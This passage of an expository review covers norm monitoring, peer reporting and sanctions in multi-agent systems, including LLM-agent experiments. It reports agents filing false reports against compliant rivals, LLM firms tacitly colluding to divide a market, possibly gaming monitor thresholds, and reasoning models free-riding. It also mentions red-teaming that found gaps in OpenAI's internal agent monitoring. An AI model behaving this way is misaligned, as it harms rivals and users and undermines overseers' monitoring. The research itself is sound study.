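To track whether a duty is active, fulfilled or unfulfilled, a monitor has to observe the condition that starts the duty, the act that fulfils it and the deadline. *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2014) gives a procedure in which the monitor must observe the condition that starts a prohibition, the act that violates it and the deadline that ends it.

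The office-supplies marketplace can make all three observations for its payment rule, because its own records show who won, when the auction closed and when the money arrived. Other rules concern acts it cannot observe. If it forbids price fixing, for example, two sellers' agents could still agree on a price through another service. The marketplace would see only two similar prices, which might have an innocent explanation.

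Some acts can be observed, but only with a lot of resources. Alechina and colleagues give the example of a long motorway, where installing speed cameras along the whole length would cost too much. Criado, in *Resource-bounded Norm Monitoring In Multi-agent Systems*, objects that researchers often assume monitoring takes no resources, and presents a monitor that selects which of its limited resources to use.

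A rule may also contain words that a program cannot easily check. In another of Alechina and colleagues' examples, a university requires lecturers to return feedback to students by a deadline. Software cannot easily assess the quality of the feedback. It can check that the message contains a grade and a minimum amount of text about each part of the work, but a lecturer who pasted the same paragraphs into every message would pass this check.

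A marketplace can ban bidding without intending to pay, but it cannot see the intentions of other people's agents. It would have to monitor a substitute, such as the number of auctions a buyer has won but not paid for.

A monitor can sometimes infer actions it did not observe from their effects. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) describes two ways to do this, and in the paper's experiments both detected more violations than traditional monitoring. For example, if a seller's stock fell by 100 boxes and the marketplace had no record of a sale, the monitor might infer that the seller had traded privately, in breach of the terms. That inference could be wrong, because something else, such as a burst pipe, could have ruined the boxes.

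### Missed violations and false accusations

Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout (2013), in *Monitoring Norm Violations in Multi-Agent Systems*, describe a monitor by what it cannot rule out. If r is the true history of the system, m(r) is the set of histories that the monitor considers possible after making its observations. The monitor can then reach one of three verdicts:

- violation, if every history in m(r) breaks the norm
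- compliance, if every history in m(r) obeys the norm
- undecided, if some histories in m(r) break the norm and others obey it

Suppose the marketplace's bank reports the date a payment arrives but not the time. The hospital wins an auction at 10:00 on Monday and must pay by 10:00 on Tuesday. In history A its money arrives at 9:00 on Tuesday, and in history B at 11:00. The monitor receives the report "paid on Tuesday" in both cases, so m(A) and m(B) each contain both A, which obeys the norm, and B, which breaks it. The monitor is therefore undecided. A payment dated Monday would have proved compliance, and one dated Wednesday would have proved a violation.

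Bulling and colleagues call a monitor sound for a norm if it reports only real violations, and complete if it reports all of them. The marketplace's monitor is sound but not complete, because it never reports the payment at 11:00. It is sound because the true history is always among those it considers possible. It reports a violation only when all these histories break the norm, so the true one must break it too. False accusations therefore have a different origin from missed violations. A monitor misses violations when it has too little information, but it makes a false accusation only if it rules out what really happened, as a faulty camera might. (Bulling and colleagues count compliance as the positive result, so they call a false accusation a "false negative", the opposite of the usual convention.)

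The organisation can still punish innocent agents if it acts on undecided cases. If the marketplace takes a deposit whenever a payment is dated Tuesday, it will punish the innocent hospital in history A, but if it never takes a deposit in such cases, it will let the guilty hospital off in history B.

Several weak monitors may together do what none can do alone, since each rules out different histories. Bulling and colleagues give the example of two cars approaching a narrow stretch of road from opposite ends. The car from the right has priority, and the cars must never be on the stretch together. A monitor that records only whether the left-hand car got across first would miss a case in which both cars entered and left together. They therefore combine three monitors, each of which detects one mistake by the left-hand car: entering the stretch while the other car is waiting, while the other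 car is already on it, or at the same moment as the other car. Together, the monitors detect every violation and nothing else. Checking whether a set of monitors does this is PSPACE-complete, so it may take impractically long for a large system.

If better observation is impossible or too expensive, the organisation can change the rule to fit the monitor. Alechina and colleagues consider a road with a limit of 60 miles per hour and a camera that detects only whether a car is going faster than 70. The camera can show that a car at 80 broke the limit, but it can never show that a car obeyed, because it cannot distinguish 60 from 70. Their algorithm rewrites a rule in terms of what the monitor can observe, so that the monitor misses as few violations of the original rule as possible. The authorities could install a few accurate cameras and enforce the exact limit near them, or install many cheap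 ones and enforce a looser limit in more places.

Alechina and colleagues add that norm-aware agents need to know which norms are actually in force to decide rationally whether to comply. This knowledge would help the agents more than the organisation. If the marketplace announced that it accepted any payment dated Tuesday, every buyer in the hospital's position would gain 14 hours. The marketplace might do better to keep the 10:00 deadline in its terms, which some buyers will meet anyway, and waive the penalty when it cannot tell whether a payment was late.

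### Where to put the monitor

An organisation also has to decide who does the monitoring. The simplest arrangement is a single central monitor. In MaNEA, the platform instead divides the work among several programs. *A Distributed Architecture for Enforcing Norms in Open MAS* (Criado, Argente and colleagues, 2012) describes the design, and the name comes from a longer article, *MaNEA* (Criado Pacheco, Argente Villaplana and colleagues, 2013). *NC4OMAS*, by Chebout, Mokhati and Badri, presents a system of the same name that sends monitoring agents into each group. The organisation can also rely on its members to report one another.

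| Arrangement | What it observes | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central monitor | All messages on the platform | All traffic has to go to one place | Anything done elsewhere |
| MaNEA | Events that agents or the platform publish | Somebody has to define an event for everything a norm mentions | Anything that produces no event |
| NC4OMAS | Calls to the platform's functions | Extra agents in every group | Acts that need no such call |
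| Members' reports | Whatever members notice, on or off the platform | Somebody has to check the reports | Violations that nobody notices or wants to report |

A central monitor can easily connect the actions of different agents, such as a delivery by one and a payment by another. Criado and colleagues describe a design by Modgil and colleagues in which observers read every message between agents and tell monitors about anything relevant to a norm. However, Vasconcelos, García-Camino and colleagues warn in *Distributed norm management for multi-agent systems* that keeping all information about norms in one place creates a bottleneck and a single point of failure.

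Even an organisation that runs the agents itself can have gaps in its monitoring. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), published by the evaluation group METR, reports such gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. According to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* (2026), OpenAI says it has since patched those that affected its production safeguards. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes its current monitoring, which has several automated layers as well as human responders.

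MaNEA reduces the traffic by letting each monitoring program subscribe only to the events it needs. An event is a record of an action, message or situation, with its type, time and origin. Suppose the marketplace requires every seller to withdraw a recalled product within a day of a recall notice. A program called the norm manager subscribes to recall notices. When one arrives, the manager activates a copy of the norm and announces it. A second program, the norm enforcer, looks up which agents are sellers and subscribes to their withdrawal events. It rewards each seller whose withdrawal event arrives within the day. It penalises the rest and publishes the penalties, so that other agents can consider them when choosing trading partners.

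The enforcer also penalises an agent that resigns from its role with a duty outstanding, so a seller cannot escape the recall by leaving. If the workload grows, the norm manager can copy itself and assign new norms to the copy. The organisation can also divide the enforcers by role or by group of agents.

MaNEA treats the absence of an event as evidence that the action didn't happen. If a seller withdraws the gloves but the event gets lost, the enforcer will penalise the seller despite its compliance. When a prohibition expires without a record of the forbidden act, the enforcer rewards the agent, even if it broke the norm unobserved. The design therefore suits actions that the platform records, such as withdrawing a listing, much better than actions that agents have to report. Criado and colleagues left norms about events outside the institution, and norms open to several interpretations,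 for future work.

NC4OMAS deals with systems in which agents form groups, and agents outside a group cannot see what happens inside it. A monitor at the edge of the system would therefore observe little, so Chebout and colleagues send a small team of agents into each group, where they request official roles like any other member. One activates norms, another applies rewards and punishments, and a manager supervises them.

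Chebout and colleagues attach monitoring code to the platform's functions, so the team does not have to question the other members. The code runs whenever an agent calls one of these functions. When an agent requests a role, for example, the code records the agent's identity and the role. This avoids much of the communication that a separate monitoring agent would need. However, the monitoring code and the team's agents share several lists, and the programmer has to prevent them from interfering with each other when they use a list at the same time. NC4OMAS can also extend a norm's deadline if the system has not reached its intended state. That may help agents that are slow to adapt, but it would be unfair to those that went to some trouble to meet the original deadline.

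### Reports by other members

All three systems have trouble with a rule like the marketplace's ban on misleading descriptions, because no event or function call marks a description as misleading. Rival sellers are well placed to notice a misleading description because they know the products.

Members may need a reason to look for violations. *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2016) proposes rewarding them with tokens. An agent spends a token to perform an action and earns tokens by detecting violations. If all violations are accidental, the mechanism can achieve perfect enforcement, with members monitoring every action. If agents violate the norm deliberately for gain, the designer can make violations as rare as desired. Deliberate violations might not disappear altogether, because if nobody broke the norm, nobody would earn tokens by monitoring, and breaking it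 would become safe again. Simulations supported the theory for systems with as few as 1,000 agents.

Criado and colleagues point out that leaving detection to members burdens every agent's programmer, who must build the ability to detect violations into the agent. Language-model agents make this easier because they can read a rival's product description and write a complaint about it, but they can also write complaints about rivals that have done nothing wrong.

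In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Yaowen Ye and Jacob Steinhardt tested how well reporting works among such agents in three simulated environments. In the first, 16 to 64 marketing agents posted advertisements and competed for the votes of 64 simulated users. In the second, pairs of chatbots answered the same request and five simulated users chose the better answer. In the third, 4 to 20 fishing agents shared a lake that began with 3,000 fish. The fish that remained after each round could breed, but if fewer than 100 were left, the fishery collapsed and nobody earned anything more. Ye and Steinhardt adapted the norms from Meta's advertising standards, OpenAI's usage policies and a United Nations code for fisheries.

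Half the agents in each simulation were good, meaning that they generally complied, and half were bad. Ye and Steinhardt made bad agents in four ways. They fine-tuned some on examples of bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the simulations. They gave the others one of three prompts, which ranged from an instruction to win at all costs to an explicit instruction to misuse the reporting system. They tested each of the four kinds of bad agent in three environments, making 12 settings, and ran each setting with 8 random seeds. Each simulation lasted up to 15 rounds.

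Any agent could report any other and give a reason. At first, the platform removed every reported agent, which then earned nothing for the rest of the simulation. The bad agents broke the norms more often than the good ones, and many also reported competitors that had complied. When the bad agents were fine-tuned, the platform removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones in the advertising and chatbot environments. Nobody had trained or told these agents to make false reports.

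In the fishing environment, the fine-tuned agents' reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt attribute the difference to incentives. An advertiser gains from the removal of any competitor, honest or not, whereas a fishing agent gains most from the removal of those that take too many fish. Agents prompted to win at all costs did not make this distinction, and their false reports led the platform to remove most of the fishing agents within three rounds.

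A second model, GPT-OSS-120B, also filed mostly false reports about advertisers and chatbots after the same kind of fine-tuning. More fine-tuning on bad examples produced more false reports, but adding competitors made no clear difference. Agents in the chatbot environment may have reported more than they would have without prompting. In early trials, they seldom reported even obvious violations, so Ye and Steinhardt told all of them to think about their ranking and whether their last opponent had broken a norm.

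### Five ways to handle a report

Ye and Steinhardt compared the original mechanism with four others. In all five, the evidence came from voluntary reports and the only penalty was removal.

- Naive: The platform removes every agent that anyone reports.
- Checked: A small language model, the verifier, reads the accused agent's last three rounds of actions and the reporter's reason. The platform removes the accused only if the verifier finds a clear violation.
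- Backfire: The verifier checks each report, as in Checked, but if it rejects a report, the platform removes the reporter.
- RepVote: Each agent has a reputation as a reporter, and the verifier checks an accusation only when reporters with enough combined reputation support it.
- EscRepVote: This works like RepVote, but each false report damages the reporter's reputation more than the one before.

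RepVote calculates an agent's reputation ρ from v, the number of its reports that the verifier upheld, and f, the number it rejected:

ρ = (α + v) / (α + β + v + f)

Ye and Steinhardt set α to 2 and β to 1, so a newcomer starts with a reputation of 2/3, as though it had already made two valid reports and one false one. When an agent makes a report, the platform adds the agent's reputation to a running total against the accused. The verifier checks the accusation when the total reaches 2/3, so one newcomer's report is enough. After the check, the platform updates the reputation of every agent that contributed and resets the total to zero.

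An agent can exploit this formula by mixing valid reports with false ones. If it makes one valid report for every two false ones, its reputation settles at about 1/3 and never reaches zero. EscRepVote therefore multiplies the cost of a false report by a factor k, and then by 1 for the first false report, 2 for the second, and so on:

ρ = (α + v) / (α + β + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f))

If an agent has made two valid reports and two false ones, RepVote gives it a score of (2 + 2) / (3 + 2 + 2) = 4/7, or about 0.57. EscRepVote with k = 3 gives it (2 + 2) / (3 + 2 + 3 × (1 + 2)) = 4/14, or about 0.29. Two reports from such agents would trigger a check under RepVote, while EscRepVote would require three.

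The following table lists the reputations of agents with different records. The middle column shows a version that Ye and Steinhardt considered and rejected, in which the penalty for each false report is three times as large but does not rise.

| Valid and false reports | RepVote | Fixed cost, k = 3 | EscRepVote, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 valid, 2 false | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
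| 10 valid, 10 false | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| 90 valid, 10 false | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.36 |

With a fixed penalty, the influence of an agent that lies half the time never falls below 0.25, however many reports it makes. EscRepVote reduces it almost to nothing. But EscRepVote also penalises honest agents. The last row shows that an agent that is right nine times out of ten ends up with about half the influence of a newcomer because it has made many reports. This probably mattered little in 15 rounds, but a marketplace that operates for years would need to let old mistakes expire, or its most active reporters would gradually lose influence. It would also need to recognise returning agents, which could otherwise get back to 0.67 under a new name.

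### What the simulations found

To compare the mechanisms, Ye and Steinhardt plotted the share of violators removed against the share of compliant agents removed over successive rounds. They divided the area under this curve by the area that random removal would produce, so a score of 1 is no better than chance and higher scores are better.

| Mechanism | Settings in which it scored highest | Lowest score | Highest score |
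|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0 | 0.74 | 3.14 |
| Checked | 2 | 0.92 | 5.07 |
| Backfire | 5 | 0.72 | 6.83 |
| RepVote | 1 | 1.25 | 7.65 |
| EscRepVote | 4 | 1.77 | 4.47 |

No mechanism was best in every setting. EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings and missed second place by 0.01 in the other. Backfire came first more often, but it had the lowest score overall, in the chatbot environment with fine-tuned agents. It does well when bad agents make many false reports, because each rejected report removes its author. However, it also removes good agents that make an honest mistake or whose correct report the verifier wrongly rejects. EscRepVote never removes an agent for making a false report, so it can be slower to remove bad agents, but it is more lenient towards honest mistakes. Ye and Steinhardt recommend it for designers who do not know what kind of bad agents to expect,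 and the results support that advice, since its lowest score was higher than Backfire's.

Using reputation can also save the verifier time. In eight of the twelve settings, EscRepVote used less of the verifier's time than Checked, because reports from unreliable agents often did not trigger a check. In the other four, it used more, up to 1.71 times as much.

Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that their environments are simplified and that real agents do not divide neatly into good and bad. They varied only how the platform weighs reports, not how it gathers evidence or what penalty it imposes. Every mechanism except Naive uses a language model as the verifier. The simulations did not test direct attacks on that model, which a sophisticated opponent might attempt.

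The scores also depend on a language model, GPT-5-mini, to determine which agents had really broken a norm. Its verdicts matched those of a more expensive judge for 81 to 89 per cent of agents. When the two differed, GPT-5-mini tended to miss violations, so some of the reports that Ye and Steinhardt counted as false may have been true. This alone is unlikely to explain the large difference between good and bad advertisers, since the same judge assessed both.

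The verifier inside the mechanisms was much smaller, with 0.6 billion parameters, because a large one would cost too much to run on every report. It saw only what agents did, as a real platform would, while GPT-5-mini could also read their reasoning. The verifier's mistakes matter more under EscRepVote than under Checked, because they accumulate. If it wrongly rejected a newcomer's first three reports, the newcomer's reputation would fall from 0.67 to 0.10, and the platform would largely ignore the newcomer's later reports. A marketplace using EscRepVote would be wise to have a person recheck some of the rejected reports and restore the reputation of any agent that turned out to be right.

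## Penalties and their effect on behaviour

An organisation that detects a violation can take away the offender's money, access or reputation. Human institutions have long used such penalties on people and firms, but each works on software only under certain conditions.

### What each penalty presupposes

| Penalty | On the office-supplies marketplace | What it presupposes |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | The buyer pays £50 after defaulting | The buyer's account holds £50, and somebody minds losing it |
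| Lost deposit | The marketplace keeps £50 that it already holds | The buyer could afford a deposit when it joined |
| Reduced permissions | The buyer may bid only up to £100 | The buyer wants to bid more than that |
| Lower reputation | Sellers see a worse score | Sellers check scores, and the buyer cannot easily change its name |
| Suspension | The buyer cannot bid for a week | The buyer has no equally good place to shop |
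| Exclusion | The buyer can never bid again | The marketplace can recognise the buyer if it returns |

A fine can take only what the offender has. *When Transparency Backfires* (2026) models a group whose leader may punish the other members. A member loses min(p, b), where p is the punishment the leader chose and b is the member's balance, so a member with a zero balance loses nothing. Requiring a deposit avoids this problem but also keeps out honest buyers who cannot spare the money.

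When a software agent's motives are unknown, suspension and exclusion have an advantage over fines because they limit what the agent can do even if the penalty does not deter it. A suspended buyer cannot default on another auction during its suspension, and one with a lower bidding limit cannot default on large bids.

### The agent or its owner

When the school's agent fails to pay, the marketplace takes the deposit from the school. The agent has no money of its own. Information about the loss reaches the agent only if the marketplace sends a notice and the agent's software puts it into the prompt. The penalty can still change behaviour, because the school can rewrite the agent's instructions or rent a different agent.

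But the school may not be at fault. Suppose the supplier that operates the agent replaced the underlying model overnight, and the new model misses deadlines. The school loses £50, and the supplier loses nothing unless customers start to leave or its contract requires it to repay the school. Lowering the supplier's reputation would penalise it directly but, like a ban, would also affect its other customers. It is probably fairer to take the deposit from the school and let the school recover it from the supplier, provided the school can find out what went wrong.

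### How large a sanction has to be

Suppose a violation gains the owner g. The organisation punishes a violator with probability p and wrongly punishes a compliant agent with probability q, and the sanction costs S. On average, the owner ends up with:

- g − pS by violating
- −qS by complying

An owner who cares only about the average (economists call such a person risk-neutral) does better by complying when −qS > g − pS, which rearranges to:

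(p − q)S > g

Suppose an agent gains g = 10 by breaking a rule, and is punished with probability p = 0.25 if it breaks the rule and q = 0.05 if it obeys. To deter the agent, the sanction S must be above 50, because (0.25 − 0.05) × S must exceed 10. With no false accusations, a sanction above 40 is enough. False accusations weaken deterrence because an agent that may be punished anyway has less to gain from obeying.

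If violators and compliant agents are equally likely to be sanctioned (p = q), no sanction deters anybody, however large. Ye and Steinhardt's simulations came close to this when a platform that acted on every report removed good advertisers almost as fast as bad ones. Honest agents also lose more when sanctions are larger. At S = 50 and q = 0.05, a compliant agent loses 2.50 on average each time, and it will leave if it earns less than that from taking part. Better detection reduces this loss, because raising p from 0.25 to 0.50 lowers the necessary sanction from 50 to about 22.

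For the payment rule, the marketplace can detect nearly every default from its own records, so p is close to 1 and q is close to 0. The £50 deposit can still be too small. In the earlier example, the hospital could save £200 by defaulting and buying its paper elsewhere, so the deposit would have to exceed £200. Setting the deposit as a percentage of the bid would help, since the possible savings are usually greater on large purchases.

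The organisation also has to consider every way of cheating. *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols* (2026) deals with networks that punish cheats by taking their deposits and lowering their reputations. For each situation and each way of cheating, it divides the temptation to cheat by how detectable the cheating is. It then takes the largest result, because a sanction that deters the case that is hardest to deter also deters the others. In the example above, the ratio is 10/0.20, or 50.

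All this assumes that the owner or agent treats a sanction simply as a cost. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) contrasts this view, which the economist Gary Becker formalised in 1968, with the theory that people obey mainly because they regard the authority as legitimate. It also cites a study of day-care centres, where parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine. The parents apparently saw the fine as the price of being late. An agent interprets a penalty the same way if it reads "or lose its deposit" as offering a choice.

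### Firms that divide a market

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test so far of sanctions on language-model agents. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) give the reasoning behind the test in a companion paper with the same main title. They argue that prompts and training may not hold once an agent is under pressure to reach a goal, so designers should also ask which environments make compliance the agent's best response.

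The experiment used a Cournot market, a standard economic model in which firms choose quantities and the price follows from the total. Two firms each made two products, A and B. If the firms together produce Q units of a product, its price is:

P = α − Q/β

The experiment set out to replicate earlier work by Lin and colleagues, which used α = 100 and β = 2. One firm could make A for $40 and B for $50, and the other had the opposite costs. With these figures, competing firms would each make about 47 units of their cheaper product and 27 of the other, and earn about $1,444 a round. If each made only its cheaper product, it would produce 60 units, the price would rise from about $63 to $70, and each firm would earn $1,800. Economists call this market division. Lin and colleagues found that language-model agents divided the market this way without being told to collude or having any way to talk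 to each other.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each against a copy of itself and against each of the others, which made six configurations. Each configuration played 15 times under each of three regimes, or 90 runs per regime:

- Ungoverned: The firms were told only to maximise their long-run profit.
- Constitutional: The prompt also contained a fixed notice that prohibited collusion, market division and restricting output, and mentioned possible monitoring.
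- Institutional: A governance graph imposed sanctions.

### The governance graph

A governance graph is a public, machine-readable file that lists the states a firm can be in and the permitted moves between them. The main path runs from Active to Warning, Fined and Suspended. A warning costs nothing. Fines take 35, 75 or 100 per cent of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200, and a suspended firm produces nothing for a fixed period, such as five rounds. Other paths lead back to Active. Warnings and suspensions expire, and a firm that stops dividing the market for two rounds can earn a credit that lowers its fine by one level.

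Each round went as follows:

1. Each firm received a notice of its own status, its rival's status and how to regain good standing.
2. The firms chose their quantities.
3. A program called the Oracle checked the public market history for four signals: firms changing output together, firms' outputs staying unusually similar, one firm dominating a product, and a firm specialising in one product. It used fixed thresholds and no language model. If the signals crossed them, it opened a case.
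4. A set of rules in the public file matched the case and the firm's current state to a move on the graph.
5. The Controller checked that the graph allowed the move and that any waiting period had passed. It then changed the firm's state, applied the fine or credit, and added an entry to a permanent log.
6. The market set prices and profits.

(This Controller imposes penalties. It does not check and block messages as the controllers described earlier do.)

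Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give the deterrence condition as pS ≥ Δπ, where p is the probability of a penalty, S is its size and Δπ is the extra profit from collusion. This is the same as the condition derived above when there are no false accusations. With Lin and colleagues' figures, Δπ is about $356 a round. A first-level fine takes 35 per cent of $1,800, or $630, so it deters a rational firm if collusion is fined at least 56 per cent of the time. At the third level, the firm loses the whole $1,800, so penalising collusion 20 per cent of the time is enough.

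### Results of the market experiment

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues graded each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe). The grade depended on how concentrated each product's market was and how far each firm specialised, compared with ordinary competition. Complete market division would count as severe.

| | Ungoverned | Prohibition only | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
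| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with only mild signs | 11.1% | 11.1% | 47.8% |
| Mean total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The graph reduced collusion in all six configurations, but the written prohibition had no reliable effect. The prohibition lowered the mean tier from 3.20 to 2.40 for Grok-4 Fast but raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 for GPT-5 Mini. Under the graph, the firms received 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. The Controller refused 244 other requests for suspension because the collusion had not lasted long enough.

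This is strong evidence that the whole package works in this market, but weaker evidence that the fines themselves changed firms' behaviour. The notices also included repeated instructions to "diversify across commodities", and diversifying lowers a firm's collusion tier. The prohibition banned specialisation too, but its fixed text contained no information about how the firm was doing and included an instruction to maximise the firm's own profit. A firm under the graph may therefore have changed its behaviour because it got a clear and timely instruction, regardless of the fine. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to test one regime with the notices but no fines, and another with fines but no advice.

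The comparison also favours the graph because Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues chose its settings through trial runs, looking for a reduction in severe collusion, but used only one version of the prohibition. They then fixed the settings and collected new runs for the results, so the improvement is not an accident of the trials. But a prohibition chosen the same way might have done better.

The Oracle looks for concentration and specialisation, which the final grade also measures. Two firms that each cut their output of both products could raise prices without affecting either measure much, although the Oracle's other signals might detect them. Profits fell under the graph, but fines probably account for part of the fall, so it does not measure how much customers gained. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms might learn to satisfy fixed thresholds while still colluding.

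The experiment also does not measure q, the rate of false accusations. The institution issued a warning, imposed a fine or took some other action in 81 of the 90 runs. 43 runs ended with only mild signs of collusion, so the institution must have acted in at least 34 of those 43. Some of the firms in these runs may have started to collude and stopped when the institution intervened, which would be a success, but others may never have colluded.

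### Separating the sanction from the norm

The governance graph leaves sanctions to a central institution. Yan, Nardin and colleagues wanted agents to be able to sanction each other, and their 2024 paper, *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*, extends the NPL language for this purpose. In the extended language, NPL(s), a programmer writes the sanction as a separate rule with its own condition. The marketplace's payment rule could become:

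```
norm pay: won(B, A)
  -> obligation(B, not cancelled(A), paid(B, A), '24 hours')
  if unfulfilled: late(B, A) .

sanction-rule late(B, A): not page_down(A)
  -> sanction(B, forfeit_deposit(A)) .
```

If the school misses the deadline, the program checks the second rule, under which the school forfeits its deposit only if the marketplace's payment page was working. The same sanction rule can apply to several norms. Agents can also have different sanction rules, so one agent may punish a violation that another forgives.

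NPL(s) only records that a sanction is due, and someone has to carry it out. In Yan and colleagues' example, an agent called Alice fails to complete a task within three seconds. Because she has no emergency, the program creates a fine, and a second norm gives an agent called Bob two seconds to apply it. If Bob doesn't apply it in time, a further rule calls for his removal from the system.

One agent design has a Detector that notices violations, an Evaluator that chooses a sanction in light of the offender's record, and an Executor that applies it. Its case study is a laboratory plant that fills bottles with yoghurt. One agent estimates how fast liquid flows through a valve, and another supervises the filling station. If the valve agent's record of accuracy falls too low, the supervisor makes it adjust its estimate. After three violations in a row, the supervisor starts the valve's cleaning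 procedure. After five, the agent that runs the plant stops sending orders to the station and asks for a manual repair.

These measures correct the fault or send the work elsewhere, so they don't require the valve agent to dislike anything. An organisation that controls the software, or can persuade its owner to change it, may find such sanctions more useful than fines. Yan and colleagues assumed that Executors always obey, and left testing the design in the real plant to future work.

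### Exclusion by peers

Members of a group can also punish an agent by refusing to deal with it. Perreau de Pinninck, Sierra and Schorlemmer (2007), in *Distributed Norm Enforcement via Ostracism*, simulated this with 100 agents in a network. In each of 1,000 rounds, every agent looked for a partner by following links through the network. The partners then played a prisoner's dilemma, in which the norm was to cooperate. Each earned 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, it earned 5 and the other earned nothing.

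Violators always defected. "Meek" agents always cooperated and did nothing about violators. Enforcers also cooperated, but they blocked any agent that had defected against them and told the agents along the path between them. An enforcer would not play with a violator it had blocked, or let that violator reach other agents through it. A violator whose neighbours all blocked it was cut off from everyone.

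Blocking reduced the violations that cooperative agents suffered, and with enough enforcers it made cooperation more profitable than defection. When a tenth of the agents were violators, this required more than 1.25 enforcers for each meek agent, so that enforcers made up about half the population. When half were violators, a ratio of 0.7 was enough, or about a fifth of the population. Meek agents suffered more violations as the number of enforcers grew, because violators had fewer other agents to exploit, but they still earned more overall because they also played more often with cooperators.

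The simulation made the generous assumptions that agents never lied about each other, always knew what their partner had done, and lost nothing by blocking others. Blocks were permanent. Agents also could not change strategy, so the simulation could show when cooperation would benefit an agent, but not whether any agent would switch to it.

### Central and peer penalties compared

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compared several of these methods in one simulated marketplace. Eighteen agents running on DeepSeek-V3 bartered three goods for 200 rounds. Each could make only one good and benefited only from the other two, and an agent that received goods could keep them without delivering its own. Ng and Shen prompted the agents to maximise their own total benefit. From round 51, they also added programs that always cheated, and there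 were 16 of these by the end.

| Mechanism | How it works | Total benefit to honest agents |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | A neutral program carries out the trade, so neither side can cheat | 1,556 |
| Changing links | Agents drop partners who cheat and seek new ones | 1,352 |
| Governance graph | Warnings, then fines of 2, 4 and 6, then suspension for three rounds | 1,288 |
| Communication only | Agents can warn each other | 1,209 |
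| Contracts | A party that breaks a signed contract pays 6 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation | Everyone sees each agent's score | 1,105 |
| Complaints | The accuser pays 1 to file, and a guilty agent pays 5 | 852 |
| Costly sanctions | An agent spends 1 to take 3 from another | 685 |

The governance graph did only slightly better than communication alone, though it spread benefits most evenly. Mediation, which did best, is a form of regimentation because it makes cheating impossible in the trades it handles. But Ng and Shen ran each mechanism only once, so the small differences may be due to chance. The added cheats were also fixed programs that could not respond to penalties, so the comparison favours methods that keep cheats out over methods that try to deter them.

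Ng and Shen attribute the poor result for costly sanctions to agents leaving others to pay for punishment, but this explanation seems incomplete. If nobody had paid for punishment, the market should have done about as well as with communication alone. Instead, honest agents gained 189 in the first 50 rounds, before any cheats arrived, compared with 318 under communication alone. More probably, either the punishments destroyed value or the threat of them discouraged trade.

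### Public goods games

Economists have studied this kind of punishment for decades with public goods games, in which each player decides how much money to put into a shared pool. The pool grows and the players divide it equally, so the group does best if everyone contributes, but each player does best by keeping their own money. Among people, contributions usually start at about half of what the players have and then decline. In many experiments, they decline less if players can pay to punish those who contribute little.

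In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had groups of seven language-model agents play this game for 15 rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens a round and joined one of two institutions. The total contributed within an institution was multiplied by 1.6 and shared among its members. If all seven agents were in the same institution, each got back only about 0.23 tokens for every token it contributed. Members of the sanctioning institution had another 20 tokens to spend on rewarding or punishing each other. Each token spent could either give another member one token or take three away.

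| Players | Average contribution, out of 20 | Decisions to contribute 5 or less | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, in an earlier study | 18.3 | Not reported | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.71 | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.71 | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.07 | 0% | 0.71 |
| o1-preview | 9.24 | 51% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.39 | 69% | 0.60 |

People punished more often than they rewarded, while every model did the opposite. Models trained to reason step by step, such as o1-mini, generally contributed less than the others. In one explanation, o1-mini cited its institution's lack of any means of enforcement and wrote that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff". However, o3-mini's average contribution rose from 9.28 to 12.57 as the amount of reasoning increased, though the highest figure comes from a single run. These models date from 2024 and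 early 2025.

The agents chose their own institution, so Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cannot tell whether sanctions made agents contribute or whether agents that would have contributed anyway chose the sanctioning institution. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, compared games with and without the option to punish. The option lowered final contributions in four of the nine models for which he could make the comparison, in one case by more than half of what the agents had. Contributions fell most in the models that spent the most on punishment. Several models already contributed nearly everything without punishment, so punishment could hardly have raised their contributions, but that does not explain the falls.

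Punishment has also worked among agents as it does among people. In *Bias Cascade* (2026), agents used punishment in every repeated run, and their final contributions were always higher than in games without it. Contributions stayed higher after the first punishments, even though no agent punished again. An organisation therefore cannot assume that punishment will have the same effect on different models.

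### Whether agents respond to the size of a sanction

The deterrence condition predicts that behaviour will change once the sanction passes a certain size. Bin Tareaf tested a similar prediction with a bargaining game in which one agent offers another a share of 100 points. Normally, neither gets anything if the second agent refuses, so the second agent gains by accepting any offer. In a modified version, the second agent received 40 points for refusing, so it should have refused every offer below 40.

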